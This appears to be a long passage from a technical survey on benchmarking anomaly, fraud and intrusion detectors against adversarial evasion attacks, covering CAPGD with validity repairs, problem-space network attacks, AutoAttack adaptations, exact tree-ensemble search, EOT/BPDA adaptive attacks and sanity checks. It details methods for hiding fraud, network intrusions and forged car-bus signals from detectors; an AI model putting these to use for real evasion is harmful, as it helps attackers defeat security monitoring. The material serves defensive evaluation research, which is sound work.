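The attack is a version of PGD called CAPGD, which takes ten steps within their usual L∞ bound of 0.1. Under C1, each step has the form

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π_rules( Π_ε( xᵗ + Δᵗ ) )

where Δᵗ is the change the attack proposes, Π_ε is PGD's projection onto the allowed region, and Π_rules repairs the record. C2 first multiplies Δᵗ by the mask, which is 1 for each feature the attacker can change and 0 for the rest.

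On the Lending Club data, the repair enforces the standard formula for a loan with equal monthly payments:

instalment = P · r(1 + r)ⁿ / ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

where P is the amount, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of months. After each step, the repair overwrites the instalment with the value from this formula.

The online-fraud data (IEEE-CIS) and the simulated card payments (Sparkov) need a different repair because many of their fields are categories. A detector usually receives a category as a one-hot block, a set of columns with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers can turn a Visa card, (1, 0, 0), into (0.9, 0.1, 0), an invalid mix of Visa and Mastercard. The repair sets the largest value in each block to 1 and the others to 0.

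With ε = 0.1, this repair always restores the original category, because the original column can't fall below 0.9 and no other column can rise above 0.1. C1 and C2 therefore don't cover the case of a thief who buys from a different kind of shop. To include such changes, a benchmark needs a separate limit for them, such as one changed category per payment.

### One repair step on a loan

A made-up applicant requests a loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 12% a year, or 1% a month. The formula gives an instalment of $332.14. The applicant has had eight credit accounts, all still open. In this example, the standard deviations are $8,000 for the amount, 5 percentage points for the annual rate, $250 for the instalment, 5 for open accounts and 12 for all accounts. The table shows one attack step that uses the full ε of 0.1.

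| Field | Original | A: no rules | C1: instalment repaired | C2: mask and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | $10,000 | $10,800 | $10,800 | $10,800 |
| Annual rate | 12% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Monthly instalment | $332.14 | $307.14 | $356.14 | $358.71 |
| Open accounts | 8 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8 |
| All accounts | 8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 8 |

Protocol A produces a record with a larger loan but a smaller instalment, and with more open accounts than total accounts. Protocol B would discard this record. C1 corrects the instalment but not the impossible account counts, because it enforces only the loan formula. Under C2, the record is valid because the mask stops the attack from changing the interest rate and the account counts, which the lender and the credit bureau control.

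The repaired instalment under C2 is $26.57 above the original, or 0.106 standard deviations, which is slightly more than ε allows. This can happen because the repair comes after the step that enforces ε. The simplest solution is to apply ε only to the fields that the attacker sets and calculate the instalment from them.

The repair can also raise the anomaly score that the attack is meant to lower. Suppose the score falls by 0.2 for each standard deviation added to the amount and rises by 0.5 for each one added to the instalment. The attack therefore raises the amount and lowers the instalment, which should reduce the score by 0.07. But the repair leaves the instalment higher than it was before the attack, and the score ends up 0.033 higher. If the gradient stays the same, the next step fails in the same way.

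A better attack treats the instalment as a function of the amount. Raising the amount by one standard deviation raises the instalment by about 1.06 standard deviations, so the score rises by 0.5 × 1.06 − 0.2 = 0.33. The attack should therefore lower the amount. At $9,200 the instalment is $305.57, and the score falls by 0.033. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe ConAML, an attack on industrial data that takes this approach. It computes gradients for the independent features and adjusts the dependent ones to match. Repairing after each step is easier to add to an existing attack, but the number of valid evasions it finds is only a lower bound.

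The list of rules can also be incomplete or too strict. In the papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 14 teams wrote rules for relations between features by hand, and five extracted them automatically from the data. Automatic extraction saves work but can turn a coincidence in the training data into a rule that forbids changes an attacker could make. Other researchers rely on a generative model to produce realistic records, but the review cites a test in which up to 99% of the records from such models broke the rules. It helps to run the rules on the clean data first. If many real records fail, the rules are probably wrong, or too exact for instalments that lenders round to the cent.

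### How the protocol changes the result

The table gives results for the undefended neural network, averaged over three seeds. An attack succeeds here if the altered record changes the model's prediction in either direction.

| Dataset and protocol | Share of altered records that are valid | Valid successful attacks | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lending Club**, clean | | | 0.308 |
| A | 0.1% | 3.7 | 0.105 |
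| B | 99.8% | 3.7 | 0.306 |
| C1 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 | 0.105 |
| C2 | 100% | 2,832.3 | 0.105 |
| **IEEE-CIS**, clean | | | 0.433 |
| A | 0% | 0 | 0.075 |
| B | 100% | 0 | 0.433 |
| C1 | 45.3% | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| C2 | 100% | 4.3 | 0.412 |
| **Sparkov**, clean | | | 0.626 |
| A | 0% | 0 | 0.005 |
| B | 100% | 0 | 0.626 |
| C1 | 100% | 17.0 | 0.440 |
| C2 | 100% | 13.0 | 0.501 |

On Lending Club, Protocol B understates the danger, and the repair alone accounts for most of the gap between B and C2. On Sparkov, Protocol A overstates the danger, cutting PR-AUC to almost zero while C1 leaves it at 0.440. Since C1 can't change a category at this ε, most of the extra damage under A probably comes from impossible mixtures of categories.

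Adding the mask raises the number of valid successful attacks on Lending Club but almost eliminates them on IEEE-CIS. According to Zeng and colleagues, this is because borrowers control some of the fields that matter most to the loan model, while the fraud model relies mainly on fields that only the payment platform can change.

The number of changed predictions, valid or not, supports this explanation. On Lending Club, 73.2% of the successful attacks under C1 were valid, so there were about 2,829 in total, almost exactly as many as under C2. The mask probably stopped the attack from breaking rules that C1 doesn't repair, such as the one that open accounts can't exceed all accounts, but it didn't make the attack more successful. On IEEE-CIS, C1 changed about 198 predictions, of which 47.4% were valid, and the mask reduced the total to 4.3.

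The IEEE-CIS figure therefore depends heavily on a judgement about what a thief can change, and Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative. A benchmark should list which fields its mask allows an attacker to change, and repeat the test with a more permissive mask. It should also state how many records it attacked, so that readers can calculate the success rate.

Under B, the PR-AUC on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov matches the clean score to three decimal places. None of the altered records passed the filter, and deleting them all would have left nothing to score, so the figures appear to come from the original records. Anyone who read 0.433 as a robust score would conclude that the attack had no effect, but the benchmark had not tested the network against any valid attack.

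### Rankings under A and B

Zeng and colleagues also used Square Attack, a black-box method, to compare the neural network with XGBoost and with an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two models and a logistic regression. The table gives PR-AUC under protocols A and B.

| Dataset | Protocol | Neural network | XGBoost | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | A | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 |
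| | B | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | A | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| | B | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | A | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 |
| | B | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

The ranking reverses on IEEE-CIS, with the neural network first under protocol A and last under protocol B. The ensemble narrowly overtakes XGBoost on Lending Club. XGBoost stays first on Sparkov, but the other two swap ranks. Scores on the anonymised card-fraud data, the negative control, are the same under both protocols.

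As Zeng and colleagues conclude, the protocol can determine which model someone would choose, but neither ranking shows which model best resists valid attacks. Protocol A includes impossible records. Under B, the neural network's scores are within 0.003 of its clean scores on all three datasets, so the B ranking may be little more than a ranking of clean performance. They did not run Square Attack under C1 or C2, so the benchmark has no results for XGBoost against an attack that follows the rules.

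An earlier benchmark, *TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024), covers far more models, testing over 200 deep-learning models on five tasks from finance, healthcare and security. It includes seven methods for making models more robust, and compares training with and without hundreds of thousands of synthetic records. Its attack, CAA, first runs CAPGD, then uses a slower genetic search on any record that CAPGD fails to turn into a valid evasion. CAA is therefore a stronger test than the ten CAPGD steps in *FraudBench*, and Zeng and colleagues list a comparison with CAA as future work. But *TabularBench* leaves out boosted trees, so a new benchmark could combine its attack with the masks and tree models of *FraudBench*.

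### Checking that the anomaly survives

Neither the repair nor the mask ensures that an altered anomaly is still harmful. A borrower who asks for $9,200 instead of $10,000 has changed the loan itself, and the smaller loan may be safer, in which case a lower score is correct. Overstating income, however, changes only the application and leaves the risk the same.

In a plant, it also matters whether the attack changes the sensor readings or the commands that control the equipment. In the water-network tests by Erba and colleagues, the attacker forged sensor readings while the tampering continued, so the anomaly remained. *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks* (Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an intruder who closes a valve to cut off a district's water. In the data, 0 means closed and 1 means open. Changing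 the value to 1 makes the detector report normal operation, but it also opens the valve and restores the water.

To solve this, they train two support models, a random forest and XGBoost, to distinguish normal from anomalous data. If both classify an altered anomaly as normal, they treat it as truly normal and remove it from the test.

Perales Gómez and colleagues tried this on two neural networks, one convolutional and one recurrent (an LSTM), that classify faults in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. They altered each of four million anomalous windows in up to 100 small gradient steps, stopping as soon as the network classified the window as normal. The support models rejected about 15% of the successful alterations for the convolutional network and 10% for the LSTM. Among the remaining alterations, the median change was 111% of the original window's size for the convolutional network and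 60% for the LSTM. Without the filter, both networks would have appeared about twice as robust.

They conclude that the convolutional network is more robust. However, their measure covers only the anomalies that the attack hid. After filtering, the attack had hidden about 64% of the anomalies from the convolutional network and 60% from the LSTM, so the LSTM did slightly better by the attack's success rate.

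The support models are also less accurate than the networks they help to assess, with F1 scores on clean data of 0.844 and 0.781, compared with 0.976 and 0.929 for the networks. When both support models classify an altered anomaly as normal, the alteration may have removed the fault or fooled them too, or they may never have recognised that fault. Perales Gómez and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice of support models could change the result. A builder can reduce the problem by using only anomalies that both support models recognised before the attack, and by asking an engineer to check a sample of the altered anomalies they reject.

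Detectors that compare each reading with a prediction make this problem worse. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues, 2025) studies the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic control units. The attacker controls one unit and sends false values. The attack changes only the attacker's own messages, keeps each signal within its range and rounds it to a value the message can carry.

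In one type of intrusion, a forged signal drifts over 25 messages to a random target value. Four of the detectors predict the next message from earlier ones. They caught 62–63% of this intrusion's messages before a white-box attack altered them, and 12–17% afterward. Longari and colleagues plotted some of the altered signals beside the original intrusion and the normal traffic. Some altered signals still achieved the intrusion's purpose and evaded detection. Several others were almost the same as the legitimate signal, so the intrusion had no effect.

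Following the gradient can make an intrusion lose its effect. The anomaly score measures the distance between a message and the detector's prediction, so the easiest way to lower it is to send roughly what the car would have sent anyway. Longari and colleagues compared the plots by eye, did not count how often the intrusion lost its effect, and had no vehicle to test. The fall in detection therefore overstates the number of useful evasions by an unknown amount.

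Removing harmless results afterwards has the same weakness as Protocol B, because it doesn't show whether the attacker could have evaded the detector while still achieving the aim. It is better to write the aim into the attack as another rule. For example, a forged speed might have to stay at least 20 km/h below the true speed, or a valve might have to stay no more than 20% open. The attack then enforces that limit after each step, as C1 enforces the loan formula.

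Some researchers reject the third requirement for tabular data. Dyrmishi and colleagues report an argument by Kireev and colleagues that an attack is a real threat whenever the attacker achieves their goal with a feasible record, even if the record's true label changes. This is a fair objection to requiring that the label never change, since a thief who takes $600 instead of $1,000 still profits. But a benchmark that accepts the argument has to define the attacker's goal and check that the altered input achieves it. That check would still exclude the reopened valve and the harmless car messages.

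### Feature space and problem space

Most of the attacks so far are feature-space attacks, which change the numbers a detector receives. A problem-space attack changes the real object, such as the packets in a connection, and then recomputes its features. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) formalizes the relationship between the two. Software can easily turn packets into features, but there may be no packets that produce a given set of altered features.

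Suppose a connection sends ten packets totaling 1,000 bytes over two seconds. Its average packet is 100 bytes and its rate is 500 bytes per second. A feature-space attack can raise the average to 120 bytes without changing anything else. A real attacker has to add 20 bytes to each packet, which also raises the total to 1,200 bytes and the rate to 600 bytes per second. The total and the rate are called side-effect features here, and their changes may make the connection look more suspicious.

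*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* lists the formal account's four conditions for a problem-space attack: the attacker must have a way to make the change, the object must keep its meaning, the change must survive preprocessing, and the result must look plausible. According to the paper, these conditions explain why success rates in feature space systematically overestimate what real attackers can achieve.

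Tests of network detectors differ in how strictly they keep attacked inputs valid. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs five attacks without validity rules and acknowledges that some altered flows could not exist. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) prevents negative byte counts and fractional packets. Zaro goes further and enforces eight identities between features, but notes that even this doesn't guarantee that a matching sequence of packets exists. Some features also depend on the victim's replies, which an attacker can influence only indirectly.

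*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) defends feature-space tests by arguing that every problem-space attack ultimately changes the features, so a feature-space test covers both. The argument works in only one direction. If no feature change within ε can evade the detector, no real traffic within ε of the original features can either. But a successful feature-space attack may have no real counterpart, and real changes to packets can move features by more than ε.

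Robustness in feature space can therefore be stronger evidence than a successful attack there. Zaro ran an exact search against the two tree-based detectors on up to 200 flows per attack family, so a better search could not find an evasion that this one missed. For those flows, resistance in feature space carries over to any real traffic within the same limits. Zaro tested the neural detectors only with heuristic attacks, so their resistance is less certain. It is also unclear how many of the evasions an intruder could reproduce.

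In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) attack intrusion detectors in feature space and let the attack change every feature. They therefore describe the result as a "model-space vulnerability" and don't claim that an intruder could produce the traffic. They also add random noise of the same maximum size to the same records. If the noise changes as many predictions as the attack does, the model is simply unstable and the attack has no effect beyond that of noise.

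A benchmark has to alter actual traffic to support the claim that an intruder could evade a detector. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack by Tan and colleagues that changes only outgoing packets as they leave, and achieved evasion rates of at least 64.2% on most of the classifiers tested. A less demanding option is to take a few hundred of the original packet captures, pad or delay the attacker's packets, and rerun the software that computes the features. The benchmark can then report how many feature-space evasions still work when the attacker has to produce them with real packets.

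## Assembling the attacks and checking that they work

Even with a fair budget and valid inputs, a high robust score may only mean that the attack searched badly. On card-fraud data, Zeng and colleagues measured a PR-AUC of 0.774 for XGBoost under one black-box attack and 0.002 under another. A benchmark therefore needs several attacks suited to each type of detector, and checks that show when an attack isn't working.

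### Aiming PGD at an anomaly score

Against a detector, PGD follows the anomaly score instead of a classifier's loss, raising it for normal inputs and lowering it for anomalies:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + s · α · sign(∇ₓ A(xᵗ)) )

Here, s is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly. Mirzaei and colleagues run this update for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points. The code should return the best point it found along the way, because a late step can undo earlier progress.

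Many detectors pass a raw score z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to get a value between 0 and 1. Attacking p can fail because its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p). At z = 20, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p to exactly 1, so this factor is zero and PGD can't move. The anomaly then looks impossible to hide. This is a case of gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to the attacker although the model isn't robust. Attacking z instead solves the problem without changing which inputs count as evasions, because the sigmoid keeps scores in the same order.

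The inspection detector in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* is harder to attack. It divides each image into 1,024 patches, describes each patch with a pretrained network, and measures the distance to the most similar patch from a few defect-free images. The image's anomaly score is the average of the largest 1% of these distances (about ten). The closest match can change as the attack alters a patch, which makes the gradient unstable. PGD therefore follows the gradient of a small network trained on 50 other defect-free images to predict the distances.

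On held-out data, the predictions had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the true distances. But the network was trained only on defect-free images, so it may be less accurate on defects and on heavily altered patches. The network may also be unnecessary, since Mirzaei and colleagues directly attacked the score of their detector, COBRA, which is based on an image's similarity to the closest training image. A benchmark can run the attack both with the network and directly on the score, and keep the more damaging result for each image.

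The attack's objective should also match the reported measure. The few-shot attack raises distances in the defect-free parts of an image and lowers them in the defective parts. This makes sense for attacking localisation, the task of marking where a defect is. But when the aim is to make a defective image pass as normal, raising distances in the defect-free parts can be counterproductive, because the image's score depends on its largest distances, wherever they occur. The attack should lower those distances instead.

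### What AutoAttack needs before it fits a detector

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is the standard robustness test for image classifiers. It runs four attacks with preset settings and counts a classifier as robust on an image only if all four fail. Each attack needs a change before it can be used against an anomaly score.

| Component | How it works | Change for a detector |
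|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | PGD that shortens its steps when progress stalls | Replace the loss with the signed anomaly score |
| Auto-PGD with DLR loss | The same search, with a loss that compares class outputs | Leave it out, except for classifiers with at least three classes |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary | Define the boundary as the alarm threshold |
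| Square | Changes random blocks of pixels and keeps changes that help | Use the anomaly score as the objective; in tables, change random groups of features |

DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio". Logits are a classifier's raw outputs, one for each class. If z_y is the output for the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest outputs, then

DLR = −( z_y − largest other output ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

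If the outputs are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, DLR is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The attack succeeds once DLR is positive. Multiplying every output by 100 leaves DLR unchanged but could make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish.

DLR is undefined for a single anomaly score, which has no other output to compare with, and for a two-class fraud model, which has no third-largest output. It works for a classifier with 29 classes, such as normal operation and 28 faults, but an attacker who wants to hide a fault should target the normal class rather than any wrong class. A detector benchmark loses little by leaving DLR out, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the scale of a raw anomaly score doesn't affect it.

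FAB needs a threshold to define success. In the two-feature example from the first section, the fault is at (2.0, 0.1), the score is x₁² + 4x₂², and the threshold is 2.5. The smallest L∞ change that prevents an alarm is about 0.42. It sets the pressure to zero and lowers the temperature to √2.5, or 1.58.

The benchmark also has to combine the attacks differently when it reports AUROC, by finding each input's worst score across all attacks before calculating AUROC. The worst score is the lowest one for an anomaly and, under a two-sided attack, the highest one for a normal input. Suppose two normal inputs both score 2. One attack gives two anomalies scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 3. Each attack alone gives an AUROC of 0.5, but if the benchmark keeps the lower score for each anomaly, both score 1 and AUROC falls to zero.

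AutoAttack normally stops attacking an image as soon as the predicted class changes. That is enough to measure accuracy, but AUROC can keep falling as an anomaly's score drops further below the threshold. This may be one reason AutoAttack did less damage to COBRA than PGD did on five of the six datasets that Mirzaei and colleagues used to compare attacks. The first four datasets below are general image collections, with one class at a time treated as normal.

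| Dataset | AUROC without attack | AutoAttack | PGD, 1,000 steps | Lowest result, with its attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7 | 65.9 | 62.3 | 60.7, Adaptive AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.9 | 54.8 | 51.7 | 50.1, Adaptive AutoAttack |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.1 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 87.4, AutoAttack |
| ImageNet | 85.2 | 59.4 | 57.0 | 53.6, a composite attack |
| MVTec AD | 89.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 74.8, Adaptive AutoAttack |
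| VisA | 75.2 | 74.9 | 73.8 | 71.6, Adaptive AutoAttack |

Mirzaei and colleagues use PGD for their main results, but PGD wasn't the strongest attack on any of these datasets. Keeping the worst score for each image might lower the results further.

### Choosing attacks for each type of detector

No single attack suits every detector. The following suite covers the main types.

| Detector | Main attacks | Additional attack |
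|---|---|---|
| Neural network | PGD or Auto-PGD on the raw score, with restarts | Square, in case the gradients mislead |
| Nearest-neighbour detector | PGD on the score itself and on a learned substitute | Square on the true score |
| Tree ensemble | Square and threshold-aware search | Exact search on a sample |
| Any detector that reveals only alarms | HopSkipJump | Transfer from a substitute model |
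| Detector with random or non-differentiable preprocessing | An adaptive attack that includes the preprocessing | Square on the complete system |

CAA is a good starting point for attacking neural networks on tabular data. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) introduced it in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* because they believed these models lacked an effective attack. Simonetto also uses it in *TabularBench*.

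HopSkipJump uses only whether the detector raises an alarm, unlike Square, which uses a numerical score. It starts from an input that raises no alarm, such as a normal record, and moves it towards the anomaly until it reaches the edge of the no-alarm region. There it makes small random changes and uses the detector's outputs to estimate which direction leads back into that region. It takes a step that way, then moves towards the anomaly again. Repeating this brings the altered input closer to the original anomaly. The standard method searches for the smallest change without a fixed limit ε, so the benchmark has to reject results that lie too far from the original anomaly.

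Black-box attacks are worth running even when gradients are available. Zaro attacked two neural intrusion detectors with ten-step white-box PGD and with SimBA, a black-box search that tries increasing and decreasing each feature in turn. The table shows the percentage of attack flows still detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Method | Convolutional network, ε = 0.2 | Convolutional network, ε = 0.5 | Transformer, ε = 0.2 | Transformer, ε = 0.5 |
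|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 99.9 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| PGD on a substitute network | 99.7 | 75.8 | 99.7 | 97.4 |
| White-box PGD | 97.0 | 22.0 | 98.7 | 82.4 |
| SimBA | 90.9 | 18.7 | 94.6 | 66.7 |

SimBA did more damage than white-box PGD in every column. Ten PGD steps were probably too few, but the attacks also used different samples, with 14,642 flows per run for PGD and only 2,253 for SimBA. Botnet and web attacks, on which the neural detectors are least robust, appear to make up about 11% of the SimBA sample and under 2% of the PGD sample. Running both attacks on the same flows would separate the effect of the step count from that of the sample.

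### Searching the thresholds of a tree ensemble

A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees, each of which checks whether certain features are above or below fixed thresholds. The ensemble's score changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and an attack that tries only the two ends of a feature's allowed range can miss an evasion between them. For example, if a feature has the value 2.0, ε is 1.0, and the score drops only between 2.3 and 2.6, SimBA tries 1.0 and 3.0 and misses the drop.

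Zaro's threshold-aware search reads the thresholds from the trees:

1. For one feature, it lists the thresholds within ε of the original value.
2. It tries a value just below and just above each threshold, as well as the two ends of the range.
3. It keeps the value with the lowest anomaly score and moves to the next feature.
4. It goes through all the modifiable features three times.

In the example, it tries a value just above 2.3 and finds the evasion. If more than 24 thresholds lie in the range, it tries a random 24 of them. Otherwise it tries them all, so no other value of that feature alone could lower the score further.

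The search can still miss an evasion that needs two features to change together, if neither change helps by itself. To cover such cases, Zaro uses an exact method that Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph published in 2016. It turns the problem into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. The conditions work as follows:

- A variable for each threshold is 1 if the feature is below it and 0 otherwise. These variables must be consistent, since a value below 2.3 is also below 2.6.
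- A variable for each leaf, the end point of a path through a tree, is 1 if the input reaches it. The input reaches exactly one leaf per tree, and that leaf must match the thresholds along its path.
- Every feature stays within its permitted range, and features outside the attacker's control keep their values.
- The combined output of the chosen leaves is below the alarm threshold.

If a solver finds values that meet all the conditions, the benchmark runs the resulting input through the real detector to confirm that it evades detection. If the solver proves that no such values exist, no attack within these limits can hide that flow. Zaro also required whole numbers where the data have them, and kept each minimum, mean and maximum in the right order.

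The exact search covered up to 200 flows per attack family in each of five runs. It found 55 confirmed evasions and left 49 flows undecided, either because time ran out or because the solver's answer didn't evade the real detector. The last row of the table gives the percentage of flows detected as ranges because of these undecided flows.

| Search | Random forest, ε = 0.2 | Random forest, ε = 0.5 | XGBoost, ε = 0.2 | XGBoost, ε = 0.5 |
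|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold-aware | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Exact | 99.8–99.9 | 98.8–99.3 | 100.0 | 99.3–99.7 |

For XGBoost at ε = 0.2, the threshold-aware search left 0.3% of flows undetected, while the exact search certified essentially all of them. An attack can't find evasions that an exact search has ruled out, so the two searches probably used different flows or differed in how they treated flows that the detector already missed. The gap is too small to change Zaro's conclusion, but a benchmark should give both searches the same inputs.

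Zaro suspects that the trees resist because many of their thresholds apply to server replies and protocol flags, which the attacker can't change. Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) report much worse results for trees in *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*. They trained a small neural network on data from electric-vehicle charging stations, attacked it with PGD, and passed the altered records to other detectors. Random forest detected 91.0% of the original anomalies, 68.2% at ε = 0.31 and 49.9% at ε = 0.91. XGBoost's results were almost the same. In Zaro's tests, PGD on a substitute network had almost no effect on either kind of tree ensemble, even at ε = 0.5.

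The two studies differ in their datasets and in which features the attacker could change. Meskini and colleagues let the attacker change every continuous feature, while Zaro allowed changes to 42 of 82 features. Neither study is enough to conclude that tree ensembles are robust or fragile in general.

The choice of transfer attack also mattered. Random forest had a detection rate of 76.2% at ε = 0.91 against DIM, an attack that randomly transforms the input to make evasions transfer better. Image researchers developed DIM, and random transformations may make little sense for a record with six fields. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, since the substitute or the method may have caused the failure.

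### Adaptive attacks

Some defences alter the input before scoring it, and an attack that ignores them follows the wrong gradient. The few-shot inspection study uses two such defences. One shifts the image by up to seven pixels in each direction, scores eight versions of it, and takes the median score at each location. The other passes the description of each patch through a small "purifier" network trained to undo adversarial changes.

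An adaptive attack includes the defence in its calculation. To deal with random shifts, the attack averages the gradient over several of them:

g = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ A(tᵢ(x))

where t₁ to tₙ are random shifts. The method's name is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The gradient from one shift may favour a change that works only for that shift, while the average favours changes that work for most of them. The study averages over ten shifts, so each step takes ten times as much computation.

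Other defences contain a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds a pressure to the nearest kilopascal. A tiny change in the pressure usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, uses the real rounding to compute the score but computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. PGD can then keep lowering the pressure until the reading falls from 101.6 to 101.4, where the rounded value drops from 102 to 101 and the anomaly score changes. The few-shot study uses BPDA for the pixel shifts. The study's purifier is differentiable, so the attack can compute gradients through it directly.

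When a defence is randomised, its scores are noisy, and a benchmark that keeps the best of many scores may record a lucky draw rather than a successful evasion. The benchmark should therefore score the final input again with new random shifts.

### Comparing attacks with AttackBench

Two implementations of the same attack may differ in strength. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2025) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original authors' code. The targets were nine image classifiers, some with defences.

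AttackBench allows each attack up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. A forward pass computes the output and a backward pass computes the gradient, so an attack that needs one of each per step can take 1,000 steps. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts the passes and stops the attack at the limit. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful change to the image, whereas many attack programs return only their last attempt. For attacks that need a fixed ε, AttackBench searches for the smallest ε at which they succeed.

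It then compares each attack with the best result that any of the attacks achieved on each image. Let ρ be the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero. If Sᵢ is the area under the curve of accuracy against ε for attack i, from 0 to ε₀, and S* is the same area for the combined attacks, then

optimality of attack i = (ρε₀ − Sᵢ) / (ρε₀ − S*)

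For example, suppose a model classifies all four images in a test set correctly, so ρ = 1. The smallest successful changes found by any attack are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so ε₀, the largest, is 0.4 and S*, the average, is 0.25. One attack needed changes of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The 0.6 exceeds ε₀, so it counts as 0.4, and Sᵢ is 0.275. The attack's optimality is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 83%. An attack that matches the best known result on every image scores 100%, but a stronger new attack could lower that score.

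Cinà and colleagues found large differences between versions of Auto-PGD. Under a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (the L1 norm), the original version reached 90.9% optimality on CIFAR-10, while the ART library's version reached about 26%. By default, ART starts the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up the budget of passes before the search can try smaller changes. Restarts can therefore weaken an attack when they share a fixed number of passes, although they can't weaken it when each restart gets its own budget.

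The choice of loss can matter just as much. On ImageNet with an L∞ limit, Auto-PGD scored 97% in a library that uses DLR by default and 39.1% in the original version with cross-entropy. Some versions of two other attacks computed gradients separately for two class outputs, doubling the number of backward passes. Cinà and colleagues also found programs that crashed on certain inputs.

On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit, the best version of Auto-PGD reached 97.6% optimality, a good version of ordinary PGD 93.2%, and FGSM about 63%. A well-implemented PGD is therefore a reasonable main attack. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and none reached 100% optimality, which supports combining several attacks.

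AttackBench covers only gradient attacks on image classifiers. For tabular data, *TabAttackBench* (2025) compares five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, and also measures how noticeable the changes are. A benchmark builder can adapt AttackBench's method to detectors by counting an attack as successful when it hides an anomaly, and using the detection rate without an attack as ρ. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by the AttackBench team, advises users to audit an implementation before relying on it. A builder can do this by running two implementations of each attack on a few hundred inputs and investigating any large difference.

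### Checks that expose a broken attack

Some results are impossible, or very unlikely, if an attack works properly. A benchmark should run these checks for each detector and publish the results:

1. Random changes of the same size must not do more damage than PGD.
2. More steps or restarts must not raise the robust score.
3. A larger ε must not raise the robust score.
4. With no limit on ε, the attack must succeed on almost every input.

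Comparing a gradient-based attack with random changes shows whether the gradients help the attack. Under Zaro's random changes at ε = 0.5, the convolutional network had a detection rate of 96.7%, compared with 22.0% under white-box PGD, so its gradients were clearly useful. If the two rates are similar, the detector may be robust, or its gradients may be masked.

The second check can reuse the longer runs that the evaluator already needs to set the attack budget, such as Zaro's five-pass SimBA run on the tree ensembles. If a score rises with more steps, the program is usually returning its last point instead of its best one.

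The third check also applies to the clean score, which is the result at ε = 0, so an attack should never improve detection. Yet Mirzaei and colleagues report that COBRA's AUROC on carpet images was 60.7% without an attack and 84.9% under PGD. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it rose from 92.8% to 96.4% under PGD. At least one number in each pair must be wrong, or the attack made the anomalies easier to detect. Either way, 84.9% isn't a valid robust score for carpets, and it raises COBRA's average on MVTec AD.

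The fourth check works because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace an anomaly with a normal input. Cinà and colleagues record this success rate for every attack. One program reached only 42.9% on CIFAR-10 without a limit, a clear sign that it wasn't working. Meskini and colleagues' results also look doubtful by this standard. If their features are scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.91 lets the attacker set the continuous ones to almost any value. Random forest still detected half the anomalies, although copying the values of a normal charging session would probably have hidden many of them.

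When the attacker controls only some of the features, the others may reveal the anomaly whatever the attacker does, so the benchmark should remove the mutability mask and the validity rules for this check. If the attack then succeeds everywhere but fails with them in place, the restrictions explain the failure.

An attack can pass all four checks and still miss better evasions. The few-shot study, for example, argues that the smooth decline in its detector's AUROC as ε grows indicates genuine robustness. On MVTec AD, AUROC fell from 97.9% without an attack to 67.0% at ε = 16/255. This result passes the third check, but a weak attack can also produce a smooth decline. A test at ε = 1 would be more informative, since the attacker can then choose every pixel and should be able to bring AUROC close to zero.

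### When one step beats twenty

The few-shot study tested its defended detector with FGSM, 20-step PGD and an adaptive attack that combines PGD with EOT and BPDA, all at ε = 8/255. The table gives image-level AUROC and PRO, a localisation measure based on how much of each defective region the detector marks. MPDD is a set of photographs of metal parts.

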